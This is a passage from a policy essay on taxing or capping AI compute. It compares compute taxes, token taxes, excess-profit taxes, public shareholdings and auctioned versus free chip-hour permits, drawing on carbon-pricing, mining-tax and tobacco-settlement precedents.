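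*Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same Canadians before and after the charge began, and found that they often underestimated their rebates. Telling them the true amount could deepen the divide between supporters of different parties. Canada's experience is strong evidence that a dividend larger than the cost isn't enough to win public support. It doesn't prove that dividends never work, because high inflation and an unpopular government also hurt the charge.

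Carney ended the part of the system that sent money to voters but kept a separate charge for large industrial polluters, who pay only for emissions above a standard for their industry and so keep most of the rent. Companies' support may explain why the industrial charge survived, but most voters had also never noticed it.

A charge on AI computing would be similarly hard to notice, which might protect it, but the dividend might be hard to notice too. The $20 billion from the chip-hour auction would give each American about $59 a year, compared with $45,000 in the AI 2040 scenario, and few people would campaign to keep a payment that small.

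### How companies can capture a tax

A tax can leave companies with most of the rent if they obtain a low rate, an exemption or a generous credit. In May 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40 per cent tax on mining companies' unusually high profits. The industry spent about A$22 million on advertising against it. In June, partly because of the dispute, the governing party replaced the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, with Julia Gillard. She negotiated a new version with the three largest miners, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The new version covered only iron ore and coal, had an effective rate of 22.5 per cent, and let companies deduct the market value of mines they already owned.

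The government had forecast that the tax would raise about A$2 billion for the year, but it raised only A$126 million in the first six months, partly because of lower ore prices. The next government repealed it in 2014. The miners defeated the tax even though they had few of the advantages that people usually attribute to technology companies, since they couldn't move the ore deposits to another country.

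Tax credits can also return money to companies, but less visibly. Britain put an extra 25 per cent tax on oil and gas profits in 2022, but a company could save 91 pence in tax for every pound it invested. Shell said that October that it had paid none of the new tax so far because of its British investments. A similar credit for new data centres, attached to a tax on AI companies, would return the most money to the companies expanding fastest, which would defeat the purpose of a limit. Exemptions can also spread. When Canada suspended its carbon charge on heating oil in 2023, which mostly benefited the Atlantic provinces, other provinces demanded the same for natural gas, and Saskatchewan stopped collecting the charge on that fuel.

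Joskow and Schmalensee suggest that permits are more transparent than taxes, although economists often recommend taxes because they seem more transparent. They think that the special provisions in the sulphur dioxide law were no worse than those in ordinary tax laws, and that the EPA's data merely made it easier to see who had benefited. Favouritism is fairly easy to find when a regulator publishes each company's permits, as the EPA did, but company tax returns are usually secret.

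### When the government needs the money

A government that depends on revenue from an activity may become reluctant to limit it. American states won a settlement in 1998 under which tobacco companies pay them every year for the cost of smoking. In 2003 a judge in Illinois ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company said it might then miss a payment of more than $2 billion to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, which had previously sued the company, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did so.

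The European Union has also been tempted to sell permits early to raise money. In 2023 it decided to raise €20 billion for its move away from Russian fuel by selling pollution permits, including some it had planned to auction later in the decade. This allowed more pollution in the short run. The American government's share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue creates a similar temptation to allow more chip sales.

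Dependence on the revenue can push a government to tighten the cap or to loosen it. The rent in the chip-hour market peaks at a cap of 7 billion hours, so a government with a cap of 10 billion could raise more money by tightening it, while one that had set the cap at 4 billion for safety reasons would be tempted to loosen it. If demand grew until the last hour was worth 12 − 0.5Q dollars, the most profitable cap would rise to 9 billion hours. A government that wanted more money from a fast-growing industry would keep finding reasons to raise the cap, even if the danger hadn't changed.

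Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, worry about a more distant kind of dependence. They compare a government that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil and no longer needs its citizens' work. They say most people in such countries live in abject poverty, but this is an exaggeration, since two of the countries they name, Saudi Arabia and Oman, are fairly rich. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, respond to this kind of argument by noting that developed countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly. But they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than the goodwill of whoever owns the machines.

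### Four ways to collect AI's rents

People have proposed taxing computing, AI services or unusually high profits, and taking shares in AI companies. Each of these would slow AI only if it made new projects unprofitable. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, investors want $1 billion on top of that, and the developer expects to earn $12 billion from it. The remaining $1 billion is rent. The table shows how four hypothetical charges would affect the decision to build if prices stayed the same.

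| Charge | Amount ($ billions) | Rent left ($ billions) | Does the developer build? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 per cent tax on the cost of computing | 1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 10 per cent tax on services to consumers, who provide a quarter of sales | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 50 per cent tax on profit above what investors need | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Earlier one-time transfer of half the company's shares to the public | 0 | 1.0, half of it the public's | Yes |

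#### Compute taxes

A compute tax is the only one of the four whose main effect is to slow AI, although a very low rate would mostly raise money. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advise governments not to rely on it while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because it discourages investment. They would use it more in an economy where AI systems own most of the capital and keep much of the output for their own purposes. In their simplest model, the best tax on that capital is about 4 per cent a year. But they analyse taxes only as a way to raise revenue, whereas a government that wants less frontier training would use the tax to discourage investment in it.

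Some supporters of a compute tax want it to pay for a basic income. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* opposes the tax from a free-market position and argues that both sides are too confident about what AI will do to jobs. Some politicians have started with electricity, which is easier to measure than compute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's legislators approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use. It also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.

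#### Token taxes

Developers measure and price their models' work in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill, so a 10 per cent rate would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens for the government. The customer's country would receive the tax, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving their data centres, and countries without AI companies would get some of the money.

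The tax would hardly slow development, because it would apply only to final consumers and exempt services sold to businesses. That exemption would also leave out a large part of the market. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines would pay nothing either, a problem that Irwin and colleagues list for further research. In 2025, Amodei suggested a similar tax of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from their models.

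#### Taxes on excess profits

In theory, a tax on rent does not discourage investment, because the company still earns enough to make the project worthwhile. In practice, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $15 billion, so the investors gain $5 billion overall. A 50 per cent tax on the successful company's $14 billion profit takes $7 billion and leaves them $2 billion worse off than if they had never invested. To avoid this, the government would have to refund half the losses of the nine failures, which would be unpopular.

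The revenue could also arrive after displaced workers need it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers and one company supplies the AI. At first, the company's profit grows more slowly than the replaced workers' losses, so a tax on that profit can't fully compensate them until later. At today's profits, such a tax would probably raise more from Nvidia than from developers that are still spending heavily to grow. The American government would also find it hard to tax SK hynix's profits in South Korea.

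AI companies have been fairly open to taxes of this kind. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI, which suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, and perhaps on lasting returns from AI. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expects "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". But neither company has had to respond to a detailed bill with a high rate, and the Australian miners also said they accepted tax reform in principle.

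#### Public shareholdings

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' magazine. Each company would give up a half ownership stake as a one-time tax. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes Sanders as saying that stock is far more valuable than profits.

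Senator Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 per cent payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year. Many of the companies in the fund pay small dividends or none, so it might have to sell shares to raise the $350 billion needed each year. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports the idea and says that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing its influence over the companies.

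The transfer itself wouldn't slow AI, but the fund could use its votes to do so. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those votes to block decisions they thought harmful, and Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. The commissioners would have mixed motives, because slowing the companies could also reduce the payments to citizens.

Investors might also stop funding AI companies if they feared a second transfer. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth is better in theory than a continuing tax on ordinary returns, but they call it impractical because of this fear. They prefer funds that acquire shares in other ways, for example with tax revenue. Such funds work like insurance, since they pay most if AI makes its owners rich. Shares are also harder to escape than a tax. Trammell and Ho note that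 if a company moves abroad, a government that owns part of it still receives dividends and can vote.

Free permits would cost the public less if the public fund owned shares in the companies that received them. If it owned half of every company, $10 billion of the chip-hour permits' $20 billion value would belong to citizens. But the fund would then profit from high prices too. Under the free quota in the four-company example, it would gain $112 million while customers paid an extra $352 million.

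The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) says that the bill goes far beyond anything the White House or the companies have suggested. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but that some people in the industry support sharing AI profits with the public. In 2021, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, into which large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI revived the idea in 2026, and also describe a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Kelly's plan would redistribute some of the gains without giving the public any votes.

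### Would an AI cap need free permits?

The small number of AI companies makes their opposition more dangerous and full compensation expensive. In the four-company example, an auction would take away the profits the companies earned before the limit as well as the new rent. To restore those earlier profits, the government would have to return 72 per cent of the revenue, far more than the 15 per cent figure from carbon markets. But the earlier profits came from weak competition, and it is hard to see why the public should guarantee them.

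Free AI permits would probably win fewer votes in Congress than free sulphur dioxide permits did in 1990. Nearly every state had power stations that could receive the sulphur dioxide permits, so nearly every senator could secure some for their state. The leading American AI developers are based in a few places. A legislator from Iowa or Florida would have more reason to want auction revenue for their state than free permits for a company in San Francisco. Data centres are more widely spread, so compensating their owners might win more votes.

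High expected profits also weaken the case for free permits. A company that expects to earn far more than its costs can buy permits and stay in business, although it will still fight to avoid paying. Having to buy permits could put smaller developers that spend most of their money on computing in serious financial trouble, but free permits based on past use would help them least. A payment schedule or a loan would do more for them.

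Companies will probably exploit their ability to move abroad, as European manufacturers did. This mobility is a serious objection to an auction in one country, because the government could lose both the revenue and control over the risk. But giving companies a fixed number of free permits wouldn't keep them at home, since they could sell the permits and move their computing anyway. To keep them there, the government would have to tie the free permits to the amount of computing done at home, which would reward companies for doing more of it. Charging for services where customers use them, as a token tax does, would deal with mobility better, but it wouldn't limit dangerous training abroad.

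Public concern about AI may let legislators pass a limit without the industry's consent, but the Canadian case shows that people can support a goal and still oppose paying for it. Congressional procedure may also favour a tax. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a compute tax would have a better chance of qualifying than a cap with auctioned permits.

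On balance, free permits look less necessary for passing a cap on AI than they were for passing one on power stations. If legislators still had to give some away, they could limit them to companies with data centres that the cap would leave idle, and set an end date in the original law. Power companies in Europe lost their free permits only after years of windfall profits, and AI companies with several years of permit income could afford a much larger campaign to keep theirs.
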